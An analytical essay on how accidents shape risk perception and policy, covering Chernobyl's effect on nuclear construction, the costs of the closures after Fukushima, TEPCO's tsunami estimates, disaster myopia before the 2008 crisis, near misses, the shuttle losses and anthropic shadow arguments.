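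Slovic helped develop a broader framework, the *social amplification of risk*, to describe how physically small events can have large social effects. Journalists, officials, scientists and campaigners pass on some details of an event and drop others, which can make the danger seem larger or smaller. The public's reaction then has further effects, such as new rules, lost sales or suspicion of similar technologies. The framework is a useful list of things to look for, but it predicts little because it can be made to fit almost any outcome after the fact.

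Kuran and Sunstein describe two ways an availability cascade can grow. A politician who knows nothing about reactors may infer from other people's alarm that the danger is real. Another may privately doubt the danger but say nothing, because seeming indifferent would lose votes. They call people who deliberately try to start cascades "availability entrepreneurs". Environmental groups have done this by using Chernobyl and Three Mile Island to argue for tighter regulation, and companies that want limits on lawsuits do it by publicising unusually large damages awards. Kuran and Sunstein don't regard all such campaigns as harmful, since some force a government to deal with a problem it has neglected for years.

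A *focusing event* is a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that puts a problem on the political agenda. In the 1990s, the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared several kinds of American disaster and found that their political effect depended in large part on whether an organised group was ready to use them. A community of scientists and engineers had proposals ready when earthquakes struck, but hurricanes had no comparable group and led to less debate in Congress about prevention.

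Policy also depends on who or what is blamed for an accident. A Japanese parliamentary commission concluded in 2012 that Fukushima was a man-made disaster, which shifted attention from the tsunami to the operator and its regulators. But blame can also limit what people learn from an accident. Western officials could attribute Chernobyl to a Soviet design and Soviet operators. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why Is the US So Anxious to Unlearn the Lessons* recounts that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided after Chernobyl that its own rules needed no immediate change.

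### Why Banqiao never became one

In August 1975, a typhoon brought extreme rain to Henan province in China, and the Banqiao dam and dozens of others failed. Estimates of the death toll range from about 26,000 to more than 200,000, and the higher ones include people who died of hunger and disease in the following weeks. By comparison, the United Nations' Chernobyl Forum projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed to radiation. Yet few people outside hydrology have heard of Banqiao, and hardly anyone cites it as an argument against hydropower.

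Secrecy is the obvious explanation for why the 1975 Banqiao dam failure in Henan, China, drew less attention than Chernobyl. The Chinese authorities kept the details from the public for decades. Soviet officials also said nothing at first about Chernobyl, but Swedish monitoring stations detected the radiation within two days, whereas they had no way to detect a flood in China.

That can't be the whole explanation, because accounts of the disaster have circulated abroad since the 1990s without much effect. By then it was old news, with no film of the flood and no campaign group to publicise it. Dams are also familiar, and floodwater recedes, whereas the zone around Chernobyl is still closed. Even so, a dam failure can change policy. The new Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed in 1976, killing 11 people, and the federal government responded with a national effort on dam safety. Teton was a government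 project in a country with a free press and a legislature that could demand answers.

Chinese engineers responded to Banqiao by raising the size of flood that large dams had to withstand. It therefore became a reference disaster for specialists, who may be the people who most need one, but not for the wider public. We cannot tell from one case which of its features explain this, but it shows that a large death toll alone is not enough to make a disaster a reference point for the public.

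### The missing reactors after Chernobyl

*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024), a paper labelled preliminary, gives the most ambitious estimate of Chernobyl's effect. It counts the operating reactors each year in the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. The total rose quickly until 1985, when it reached 363, and much more slowly afterwards. On average, each country added 0.301 fewer reactors a year after Chernobyl than before it. Over 38 years in 34 countries, that comes to 389 fewer reactors, nearly as many as the 441 the paper lists as operating today.

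Fifteen of the countries were democracies in 1985, and they had 294 of the 363 reactors. Their yearly growth fell by 0.696 reactors per country, while the simplest comparison showed no change in the other countries. When Makarin and colleagues accounted for national income or each country's own trend, growth also fell in the other countries, by almost 0.3 reactors a year, but it fell much more in the democracies.

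To estimate the health effects, they used satellite measurements of airborne particles from 2001 to 2020. In the estimate they used, particle levels over the nearest city fell by about a fifth when a nuclear plant opened. They converted this drop into life expectancy, which gave 816,058 life-years saved per plant, or about 318 million for the missing 389 plants. They warn against taking this total literally.

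The warning is justified, because the multiplication applies the 816,058 life-years saved by a whole plant to each of 389 reactors, and many plants have several reactors. The conversion to life expectancy also applies to people who breathe cleaner air for a lifetime, and a reactor that would have opened in 2015 could not yet have saved that many life-years.

An independent estimate suggests how far off the figure of 318 million life-years may be. The climate scientists Kharecha and Hansen calculated that nuclear power prevented an average of 76,000 deaths a year between 2000 and 2009, or roughly 170 for each of about 440 reactors. If the 389 missing reactors had opened at a steady pace over 38 years, they would have run for about 7,400 reactor-years and prevented around 1.3 million deaths. If preventing each death saved ten years of life, the total would be 13 million life-years, about a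 twenty-fifth of the 318 million. The true total could be well above or below 13 million, but 1.3 million deaths would still be an enormous loss if Chernobyl prevented 389 reactors from opening.

### Would the building have continued?

The figure of 389 is a before-and-after difference, so it represents Chernobyl's effect only if growth would otherwise have stayed at its earlier average until 2024. The same multiplication gives 882 missing reactors with the coefficient that allows for national income, and 787 with the one that allows for separate country trends. Makarin and colleagues chose the smallest of the three figures, but the wide range suggests that the estimate depends heavily on what is assumed about growth without the accident.

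The boom might well have ended even without Chernobyl. France was soon getting about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors and could hardly keep adding them at the old rate. Oil prices also collapsed early in 1986, making alternatives to nuclear power cheaper at almost the same time as the accident. Comparing the years before and after 1986 therefore cannot separate the effect of the accident from that of cheaper oil.

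A bigger problem is that Makarin and colleagues counted reactors when they began operating, many years after utilities had ordered them. The shortfall in openings in 1988, for example, was mostly due to a lack of orders in the 1970s. In the United States, orders collapsed after 1973 as growth in electricity demand fell sharply from about 7 per cent a year and construction costs and interest rates rose. Utilities placed only a handful of orders between 1975 and 1978 and none for decades afterwards. They eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, many of them before Three Mile Island. The American fleet still kept growing until about 1990 because utilities were finishing reactors they had ordered earlier.

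In a separate extrapolation, Makarin and colleagues attribute 173 missing reactors to the United States, equal to more than two-fifths of the 389. But by April 1986, American utilities had ordered no reactors for more than seven years. Blaming Chernobyl for most of the 173 therefore assumes that orders were about to resume.

The cost and fear explanations overlap, because regulators who worry about accidents demand changes that cost money, especially halfway through construction. Three Mile Island probably ended some projects that were already in financial trouble, and Chernobyl delayed others. The Seabrook plant in New Hampshire was essentially complete in 1986, but after Chernobyl the governor of neighbouring Massachusetts refused to submit evacuation plans, and the plant did not enter commercial service until 1990. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*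 (Qian, 2023), an earlier version of the study, traced the slowdown in democracies to similar construction delays. Such delays could have caused a sudden drop in openings in 1986 even if orders had collapsed earlier.

### Coal, oil and the use of an accident

Makarin and colleagues suggest that fossil-fuel interests took advantage of public fear, which would make them availability entrepreneurs in Kuran and Sunstein's sense. For the United States, they compared campaign donations from fossil-fuel companies with congressional votes on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. Before Chernobyl, members of Congress who received more of this money were, if anything, less likely to vote against nuclear power. After the accident, those who received more were more likely to vote against it. The shift was larger on close votes and on 37 bills that directly affected nuclear investment.

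The comparison follows the same politicians over time, so fixed differences between them cannot explain the result. However, companies choose whom to support and may have given to politicians who were already turning against nuclear power. Donations from fossil-fuel firms also rose by an estimated 40.5 per cent relative to those from other firms in the 1986 election cycle, but this estimate is only weakly significant. The increase mostly reflects more firms donating. Among firms that donated, the amounts did not change significantly until after Fukushima.

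Newspapers that carried more fossil-fuel advertising before Chernobyl published more anti-nuclear articles afterwards. Those with twice the ratio of fossil-fuel advertising to advertising by other large companies published about 20 per cent more of these articles. Fossil-fuel companies did not buy significantly more advertising after the accident, so if the connection is causal, editors were probably protecting revenue they already had.

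In Britain, mining unions openly sponsored some Labour members of parliament (MPs). After Chernobyl, the number of anti-nuclear speeches these MPs gave rose by an average of 0.128 a month more than it did among other MPs, compared with an overall average of 0.021 speeches a month. MPs sponsored by other unions showed no such increase, and the miners' MPs did not start talking more about health or clean water, so a general concern for public safety is an unlikely motive. But the increase began in 1987, several months after the accident. Early that year the government was deciding whether to build a reactor at Sizewell in eastern England, and the miners had lost a long strike two years before, so their MPs had reasons to attack nuclear power regardless of Chernobyl. Of the anti-nuclear speeches in the data, 43 per cent mentioned coal and 10 per cent mentioned Chernobyl.

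There is fairly good evidence that fossil-fuel interests used the accident, but weaker evidence that they stopped many reactors by doing so. The British government approved Sizewell B in 1987, and the reactor opened in 1995. In the United States there were no new orders for Congress to block. Qian's earlier finding that the slowdown was greater in democracies with large fossil-fuel reserves is also ambiguous, because countries with plenty of coal have both stronger coal lobbies and less need for nuclear power.

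### The same accident in different countries

*Policy Shock* (2017), a comparative study edited by Edward Balleisen and colleagues, examines oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in North America, Europe and Japan. It describes responses ranging from gestures that disguise inaction to stricter standards and reorganised agencies. Nuclear power is a good example of this variation because governments were reacting to the same two accidents.

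| Country | After Chernobyl | After Fukushima |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum and closed its plants | Voted in 2011 against a return to nuclear power |
| Germany | Finished reactors under construction but started no new ones | Shut eight reactors in 2011 and the last three in 2023 |
| France | Continued a large building programme | Kept its reactors and added emergency equipment |
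| Japan | Continued to build | Had every reactor offline by May 2012, then restarted some from 2015 |
| United Kingdom | Approved Sizewell B in 1987 | Went ahead with a new plant at Hinkley Point |
| United States | Made no immediate changes to its rules | Kept its reactors and required extra backup equipment |

All six countries were democracies, so democracy alone does not explain much. France and Japan had little fuel of their own and strong state support for nuclear power. Germany had coal, a large anti-nuclear movement and a Green party that had entered parliament in 1983. The contrast with non-democracies is also less clear than it looks, because Makarin and colleagues classified countries by their 1985 political systems. This puts South Korea among the non-democracies, although it held free presidential elections in 1987 and built most of its reactors after that.

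Public support for nuclear power fell more consistently than construction did. In Finland, the share of people with a positive view of nuclear energy dropped from 35 to 22 per cent after Chernobyl, but the country later approved a new reactor. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that approval has never recovered in many places, and considers Italy the most direct case of an accident making nuclear power politically impossible. Public opinion gives politicians a reason to act, but whether they do depends on what fuel their country has, which groups are organised and how much has already been invested.

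### What the closures cost after Fukushima

An accident's effect on policy is easier to judge when governments shut working reactors than when they decline to order new ones, because the owners have already paid for the working plants. Before the Fukushima accident, Japan got about 30 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power. Afterwards it first closed reactors in areas with a high risk of earthquakes, then gradually suspended the rest. To avoid blackouts, the government asked regions to cut summer electricity use by as much as 15 per cent and encouraged households to set air conditioners at 28°C or use fans instead.

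He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, compared how deaths rose with temperature in regions with different energy-saving targets. Tokyo, for instance, had a 15 per cent target in 2011, while Okinawa, which used no nuclear power, had none. Extreme temperatures killed more people where the targets were higher, especially in summer. They estimated that the energy-saving campaigns could have caused nearly 7,710 premature deaths a year. By comparison, officials in Fukushima prefecture have attributed about 2,300 deaths to the evacuation and its aftermath, and very few to radiation.

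Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) found that higher electricity prices after the accident led to more deaths in winter but not in summer. The results are compatible because they concern different pressures on households. According to He and Tanaka, prices explain only about 10 to 30 per cent of the fall in electricity use, and government appeals and social pressure explain most of the rest. So closing reactors did not make the summer deaths unavoidable. The government could have asked factories and offices for the same savings while telling older people to keep their air conditioning on.

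Some closures were reasonable at first. The Fukushima accident had shown that Japanese regulators were wrong about tsunamis, and other coastal plants might have had the same weakness. That was a good reason to inspect each plant, and perhaps to close the most exposed ones during the inspections. Keeping low-risk plants closed for years is harder to justify, particularly if nobody weighed the danger of a hot summer against the danger of another meltdown.

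Germany also changed its policy after Fukushima, although its reactors faced less danger from tsunamis than Japan's. Its government had agreed to phase out nuclear power a decade earlier and extended the reactors' lives in 2010, but it reversed the extension within months. Chancellor Angela Merkel argued that the accident had changed her view of the risk because it happened in a technologically advanced country. This was a serious argument, since Western governments had been able to dismiss Chernobyl as a Soviet failure.

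*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) puts the phase-out's cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Most of this came from deaths caused by air pollution, as coal and other fossil fuels replaced some of the lost electricity. This range supersedes the estimate of about $12 billion a year in a 2019 version of the paper.

They concluded that policymakers would have had to substantially overestimate the risk or cost of an accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a German meltdown would have cost €500 billion, and assign the phase-out's whole yearly cost to the eight reactors that closed first. Closing them would break even if they would otherwise have had one meltdown every 500 to 1,330 reactor-years. The world's reactors have run for about 20,000 reactor-years, and five melted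 down at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, a raw rate of one per 4,000 reactor-years. German reactors would have had to melt down at three to eight times that rate, which includes Chernobyl. A much costlier accident would change the answer, as would a strong aversion to catastrophes, which some people hold after reflection and not because they have misjudged the odds.

### What stricter rules achieved

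Regulation after an accident can also prevent later ones, though these successes go unseen. After Three Mile Island, American regulators required better control rooms, more simulator training and workable emergency plans. The industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, partly because its members realised that one badly run plant could ruin them all. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the end of the 1990s. Reactors also spent much more time generating electricity, so the safety improvements did not reduce output. Experience and the desire for profit may account for part of the improvement, but many of the changes addressed problems that had helped cause the 1979 accident and also existed at other plants.

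After Chernobyl, engineers modified the remaining reactors of the same design, and governments agreed to notify one another of accidents that could affect other countries. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear regulation, argues that American oversight later became lax. It cites a near miss in 2002 at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, where workers found that corrosion had eaten through most of the reactor vessel's thick steel lid. The extent of the damage suggests that the rules of the 1980s protected people only when enforced.

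Refusing to build new reactors may have made nuclear power less safe. Makarin and colleagues found that after Chernobyl the average reactor in democracies became 3.75 years older, relative to those elsewhere. Owners kept old plants running because there were few new ones to replace them. Using records of smaller incidents, they estimated that the older plants were also more likely to have accidents. They cite a risk of core damage of about 1 in 20,000 per year for the older American plants, against 1 in 60 million for one newer design. The second figure is an engineering calculation based on very little operating experience, but even a much smaller improvement would mean that some of the opposition to new plants prolonged the use of more dangerous ones.

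Makarin and colleagues did not estimate how many meltdowns the slowdown prevented, but a crude guess is possible. The missing reactors would have run for 7,400 reactor-years. At the raw historical rate of one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, there would have been about two more meltdowns, and at the rate of one per 20,000 cited for older American plants, there would probably have been none. Two more accidents on the scale of Chernobyl would have been terrible and enormously expensive, but even 8,000 deaths would be far fewer than a tenth of the 1.3 million that the missing reactors might have prevented by replacing fossil fuels.

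### How much of the decline was misjudged risk?

The evidence does not support a single percentage for how much of nuclear power's decline came from misjudged risk. American reactor orders collapsed mainly because of cost and weak demand, and since the United States had the largest fleet, a large part of the overall decline can't be attributed to Chernobyl. Delays to nearly finished plants in the 1980s were partly justified, because some of the new requirements were worth having. Governments most plausibly misjudged the risk in Italy after 1987 and in Germany after 2011, when they closed working plants even though the accidents had revealed little about those plants. Japan's first closures were a defensible response to new information, but the general shutdown probably lasted longer than was defensible.

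Where governments misjudged the risk, they may have been less wrong about meltdowns than about the alternative, coal. A minister who correctly estimated the probability of another Chernobyl could still have made the wrong decision by leaving coal out of the comparison. Deaths from air pollution are easy to overlook because they happen one at a time, mostly from heart and lung disease, and aren't attributed to a power station on death certificates. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) compares this with transport in France, where road accidents kill more than 3,000 people a year but plane and train crashes provoke more emotion.

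By April 2026, many governments were reconsidering nuclear power (Isachenkov 2026, *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again*). According to the headline, the Iran war prompted the change. The war threatened oil and gas supplies, so governments may have been responding more to a new crisis than to the years without a reactor accident.

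## Underestimating risk: record events, long calm and near misses

Germany probably overestimated the danger of another Fukushima. Before the accident, the plant's owner had underestimated the danger, preparing for a tsunami less than half as high as the one that came. Memory often leads people to underestimate risk in this way. They may treat the worst event on record as the worst possible, mistake a long quiet period for safety, or count a near miss as a success.

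### The worst event on record

The Roman poet Lucretius wrote that a fool believes the tallest mountain he has seen is the tallest there is. The essayist Nassim Taleb therefore uses the name *Lucretius problem* for the habit of treating the largest known event as the largest possible. In a passage reprinted in Value Investing World's *From Nassim Taleb in Antifragile* (2020), he describes Egyptian scribes who recorded the Nile's high-water mark and used it as their worst case. People who do this overlook that the record flood, when it came, was higher than any before it. Econlib (2018) points out that the argument needs no statistics, because the worst event either has already happened or hasn't, so the worst so far is only a minimum for how bad events can get.

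Statisticians can calculate the chance of a new record if they assume that each year's highest wave is independent of the others and that conditions on the coast stay the same. Over *n* years of records and *m* further years, the highest wave is equally likely to come in any year, so the chance that it is still to come is *m*/(*n* + *m*). A plant that runs for 40 years on a coast with 60 years of measurements therefore has a 40 per cent chance of facing a wave higher than any in the record. To bring that chance down to 1 per cent, its engineers would need 3,960 years of records. Without them, they have to look for evidence of older waves in layers of sand or build in a large safety margin.

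### Fukushima's design height

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) designed Fukushima Daiichi in the 1960s for a tsunami of 3.122 metres, the local height of the tsunami from the 1960 earthquake in Chile. That tsunami had crossed the whole Pacific, and a much weaker earthquake close to Japan could cause a higher one. In 1896 one such earthquake produced waves that reached 38 metres on the coast further north. The 1960 tsunami may still have looked like a demanding test because the Chilean earthquake is the most powerful ever recorded.

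The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) lists the later estimates. The heights below are in metres above a local reference sea level.

| Date | Basis | Height at Fukushima Daiichi |
|---|---|---|
| 1966–72 | The 1960 tsunami from Chile | 3.122 |
| 2002 | Simulations based on past Japanese earthquakes | 5.7 |
| 2008 | Trial calculation for a magnitude 8.2 earthquake anywhere along the Japan Trench | 8.4–10.2, and up to 15.7 on land |
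| 2008 | Trial calculation for a repeat of a tsunami in the year 869 | 8.7–9.2 |
| 2009 | The 2002 method with newer sea-floor and tide data | 6.1 |
| March 2011 | The actual tsunami | About 13, and 15.5 on land |

In the 2002 method, which came from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, engineers simulated variations of past earthquakes to look for waves higher than any in the historical record. TEPCO was no longer just copying an old wave, but it still started from the record and worked upwards, much like someone who adjusts too little from an anchor. It raised some of the plant's seawater pumps after the 2002 and 2009 estimates but did not act on the much higher figures of 2008. Its staff later explained that there was no record of a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima, that official bodies did not assume one could start there, and that the source of the 869 tsunami was still uncertain.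 TEPCO asked for more research, and told the regulator about the higher figures on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

The record was a poor guide for reasons that TEPCO could have discovered. Older magnitude scales barely rise above 8 however strong the earthquake is. On one of them, the magnitude 9.0 earthquake of 2011 measures 8.2, so a list of old magnitudes could make this coast look safer than it was. *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015) includes a Japanese seismologist's simpler explanation for why nobody had recorded serious tsunami damage at the site: it used to be a high cliff. TEPCO had cut the ground down from about 30 metres to 10, partly to make it easier to bring in equipment and pump seawater.

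TEPCO acted much faster on a danger it had just experienced. After an earthquake affected another of its plants in 2007, it gave Fukushima Daiichi an earthquake-resistant emergency centre and a fire-fighting system that could also pump water into the reactors. Both helped in 2011. The National Research Council's committee was puzzled that the company showed no such urgency about tsunamis. Availability is a plausible explanation, and so is cost, since a new harbour wall would have been a huge project. But TEPCO had far less disruptive options, such as sealing doorways or moving generators and batteries to higher ground.

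Hindsight makes the 2008 warning look clearer than it was. The trial figure of 15.7 metres was close to the actual 15.5 partly by luck, because it was calculated for an earthquake with about a sixteenth of the energy of the one that struck. The Onagawa plant, which belonged to another company and stood closer to the epicentre, is better evidence against TEPCO. Its engineers interviewed local people in 1968 and concluded from the tsunamis of 1896 and 1933 that a wave there would probably reach about 3 metres. They also knew of larger tsunamis in 869 and 1611, though not how high these had been at the site, and decided to build at 14.8 metres. In 2011 the ground sank by a metre and a 13-metre wave arrived. The plant stayed less than a metre above the water, and all three reactors shut down safely.

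### Long calm and disaster myopia

*Disaster Myopia in International Banking* (Guttentag and Herring, 1986) defines *disaster myopia* as a systematic tendency to underestimate the probability of rare shocks. Most bankers never live through a crisis of the worst kind, and those who do eventually retire. The longer ago the last crisis was, the harder it is to recall, and the less likely another one seems. Once the probability seems low enough, managers treat it as zero. Banks then take on more risk and hold smaller reserves, so the next shock does more damage. Competition makes this worse, because a bank that charges borrowers extra to cover a rare disaster loses business to banks that ignore the danger, which can prosper for decades.

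Guttentag and Herring wrote soon after Mexico, Brazil and other countries had trouble repaying foreign loans in 1982. At the end of that year, nine large American banks had claims on Mexico worth 45 per cent of their combined capital, and claims on Brazil worth another 49 per cent.

Calm is still evidence of safety, and the Bayesian formula shows how much. A banker who starts with an estimate of one crisis in 50 years (*a* = 1, *b* = 50) should lower it to one in 75 after 25 quiet years. The change is modest because quiet years are common even when the danger is real. If the true rate is one crisis in 50 years, there is a 60 per cent chance of seeing none in 25. Under the gamma formula the estimate keeps falling as quiet years pass but never reaches zero, so a banker who treats the risk as zero has gone further than the evidence allows. Guttentag and Herring say otherwise in a footnote, where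 they write that Bayesian learning also makes the estimate fall with time and eventually reach zero.

Old records are a poorer guide to risk in finance than they are for floods, because the economy can change completely between one crisis and the next. When it has, bankers can learn little from quiet years about the risk of a new kind of loan. Even after a crash, nobody can prove that a bank had underestimated the chance of one.

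### House prices before 2008

The financial crisis of 2008 began with American mortgages. Lenders had given many loans to people with poor credit, and banks bundled the loans into securities. Investors who bought the safest slice of a bundle would lose money only if a large share of the borrowers defaulted, so rating agencies judged these slices almost free of risk. House prices peaked in 2006 and then fell by more than a quarter nationwide. Many borrowers defaulted, and banks that had paid for mortgage securities with short-term loans could not renew those loans. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, credit froze around the world, and governments had to rescue other banks to keep the financial system running.

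U.S. house prices had often fallen in some regions, but they had not fallen sharply nationwide since the 1930s. In July 2005 an interviewer asked Ben Bernanke, then the president's chief economic adviser, about the possibility of a nationwide fall. He called it unlikely and said, "We've never had a decline in house prices on a nationwide basis."

An invented example shows how much this mattered. Suppose a bundle contains 100 mortgages, each with a 5 per cent chance of default, and the safest slice loses money only if more than 20 default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss on that slice is about 2 in 100 million. Now suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that house prices fall everywhere at once, which would raise every borrower's chance of default to 25 per cent. The average chance of default rises only from 5 to 6 per cent, but the chance of a loss on the safest slice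 rises to about 4 per cent. An analyst whose data came only from years of rising prices could estimate the average default rate quite well and still miss nearly all of the risk to this slice.

Some analysts did consider a national fall in house prices. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2008) reproduces scenarios that Lehman Brothers published in August 2005. Lehman expected losses of 5.6 per cent on a pool of subprime loans in its main scenario and 17.1 per cent in one it called "meltdown", in which prices fell by 5 per cent a year for three years. Its analysts therefore understood that falling prices would be very costly, but they gave the meltdown a probability of 5 per cent, and its total fall of about 14 per cent was roughly half the actual fall.

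Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny give a different account in *Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility* (2012). In their model, investors want safe assets and don't think about certain unlikely outcomes, so banks sell them securities that are safe only if those outcomes never occur. When news makes investors aware of a neglected outcome, they all try to sell, and prices can collapse even if nobody has borrowed much. The model explains the suddenness of the panic better than disaster myopia, which describes how banks become more exposed during a long calm. Lehman's scenarios partly fit both accounts, because its analysts had considered a national fall in house prices and thought it unlikely, but had not included one as deep as the fall that happened.

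### Incentives or memory?

Perhaps the bankers knew the danger and had good reasons to ignore it. Guttentag and Herring accept that bonuses for short-term results, or an expected government rescue, can lead a bank to take too much risk even if its managers estimate the probabilities correctly. Employees may also protect their careers by following other firms. In *Regulating Complacency* (2018), Schwarcz describes an analyst who privately doubts an investment but recommends it because other firms are buying. If it fails, the firm loses money, but the analyst can point out that everyone else made the same choice. The rewards for executives could be very large. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann calculated in *The Wages of Failure* (2010) that the top five executives at Bear Stearns and the top five at Lehman, which both collapsed in 2008, had together taken out about $2.4 billion in bonuses and share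 sales since 2000.

Incentives do not seem to be the whole explanation, however, because bankers were not more careful with their own money. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (2014), Cheng, Raina and Xiong compared the home purchases of about 400 people who worked with mortgage securities to those of lawyers and of financial analysts who covered other industries. The mortgage specialists were no more likely than the others to sell a house or put off buying one, as someone who expected a crash might have done, and some groups of them bought more property as prices rose. Fahlenbrach and Stulz likewise found in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (2011) that chief executives had not reduced their shareholdings before the crash, and lost heavily.

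These studies are good evidence that many bankers sincerely believed prices would hold up, but weaker evidence about why they believed it. A person whose bonus depends on mortgages has a motive to believe that mortgages are safe, and less reason to pay for research that might prove otherwise. Guttentag and Herring expected such incentives to work together with a long calm. Probably the quiet decades made a national fall in prices seem remote, and incentives then discouraged anyone from checking and encouraged banks to bet so much on prices holding up.

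### When a near miss reassures

A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that people learn little from near misses because they count them as successes. In their first experiment, students and NASA staff and contractors judged a fictional manager who had skipped safety checks on an unmanned spacecraft to save time. The manager's decisions were always the same, but the outcome varied. Some participants read that the mission went well. Others read that a design flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because it happened to be favorably aligned with the sun. A third group read that the alignment was unfavorable and the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the successful mission, and much lower after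 the loss.

In Dillon and Tinsley's second experiment, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive in bad weather, which could damage its wheels. Everyone saw the same data on wheel failures. One group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses, and this group was more willing to drive. A given probability of failure felt less dangerous to them. They had not necessarily lowered their estimates of that probability, so a manager who asked only for the estimates could have missed the change.

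Bogani and Faccenda (2023) found similar results for floods when they gave scenarios to 241 residents of flood-prone and safe areas. Those who read about a near miss expected less danger and damage, and were less inclined to protect themselves, whether or not they had experienced floods before.

People's reaction to a near miss depends on which part of the story they notice. Dillon's *Close encounters* defines a "resilient" near miss as one that people take as proof that they can cope, and a "vulnerable" one as a disaster that almost happened. For example, a homeowner might hear that a storm left the house undamaged (resilient) or that it threw a tree onto the neighbour's empty car (vulnerable). People take more risks after hearing the first kind of story, and the second kind counters this effect, according to an abstract reproduced in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*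 (2015). The second kind may only cancel the effect, since people who hear about a vulnerable near miss take about as many precautions as people who hear about none, according to AIHA, an American association of workplace-safety specialists.

A near miss can raise the estimated risk of disaster even when it ends harmlessly. Suppose analysts expect a plant to have one close call every 20 years (*a* = 1, *b* = 20) and have no idea what share of close calls end in disaster, so their best guess is a half. The yearly risk of disaster is then 1 in 40. The next year, the plant has a close call that ends harmlessly. The expected rate of close calls rises to 2/21 a year, while the share expected to end in disaster falls to a third, so the yearly risk rises to about 1 in 32. Someone who treats the near miss only as evidence that the plant can survive close calls will wrongly lower their estimate.

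Most of these experiments used imaginary storms and spacecraft, and real behaviour is less consistent. Dillon describes a 1998 study by Dow and Cutter of people in South Carolina who had evacuated in 1996 for Hurricane Bertha, which then missed them. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the false alarm played only a minor part in their decisions. Airlines, however, seem to learn selectively. A study of American carriers from 1990 to 2007 by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found that safety improved after accidents and obviously dangerous near misses, but not after near misses without clear signs of danger.

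### How damage came to seem normal on the space shuttle

Repeated near misses can change what engineers regard as a fault. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals, called O-rings, that hot gas was never supposed to reach. On the second flight, in 1981, gas damaged one. Engineers studied the damage, concluded that the seal could tolerate it, and classed it as an acceptable risk. When damage appeared again, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design. Vaughan argues that they were following NASA's rules when they did this.

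The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its boosters warned that cold might stiffen the seals. The discussion focused on earlier flights with damaged seals, which had happened in both warm and cool weather, so temperature did not seem to matter much. The effect of temperature is obvious only when you also count the undamaged flights. Seals were damaged on three of the 20 launches at 66°F (19°C) or above, and on all four colder launches. *Challenger* took off the next morning in near-freezing temperatures and broke apart after 73 seconds, killing its crew of seven.

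Seventeen years later, *Columbia* was lost with another seven people aboard, after a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the wing. Foam had come loose on more than four-fifths of the earlier flights for which investigators had usable pictures. In *Learning from Incidents*, written within months of the accident, Cooke (2003) blamed the lack of an effective system for learning from such earlier incidents.

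NASA's managers already knew that foam often came loose, so another harmless strike was mostly evidence that the shuttle could survive one. That justified lowering their estimate of the risk a little, but they lowered it too far. *Columbia* was on the shuttle programme's 113th flight, and 112 flights without a fatal foam strike cannot establish a risk much below 1 in 100. The physicist Richard Feynman had noticed similar overconfidence when he helped investigate *Challenger*. Managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. The shuttles eventually flew 135 times, and two were lost.

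### Catastrophes that leave no one to record them

Even with perfect memory, no historian could record a catastrophe that killed everyone. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), the astronomer Milan Ćirković and the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that this makes history look safer than it was. If half of 200 inhabited planets like Earth suffer a certain catastrophe, and only a tenth of those keep any inhabitants, 110 planets still have historians, but just 10 of them have the catastrophe in their records. The historians would put its frequency at about 9 per cent, when the true figure is 50. In general, if the catastrophe has probability *P* and observers survive it with probability *Q*, the share of surviving observers who find it in their past is *PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*). As *Q* approaches zero, so does this share, for any *P* below 1. The bias should affect estimates for events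 such as giant asteroid impacts, although craters on the Moon offer a check because their survival does not depend on ours.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects the claim of bias in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). The disagreement depends largely on whether people may count their own existence as evidence. On the imaginary planets, a historian whose planet has a clean record might compare a 50 per cent risk with a 1 per cent risk. The chance of being alive with a clean record is 50 per cent if the risk is high and 99 per cent if it is low, so the evidence favours the lower risk by about two to one. If the historian takes survival for granted and asks only how likely survivors are to have a clean record, the figures become 91 and 99.9 per cent, and the record is almost worthless as evidence. This second calculation is hard to defend because it ignores the historian's best evidence,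 which is survival itself. A prisoner who survives a firing squad is surely entitled to treat that survival as evidence that the soldiers meant to miss.

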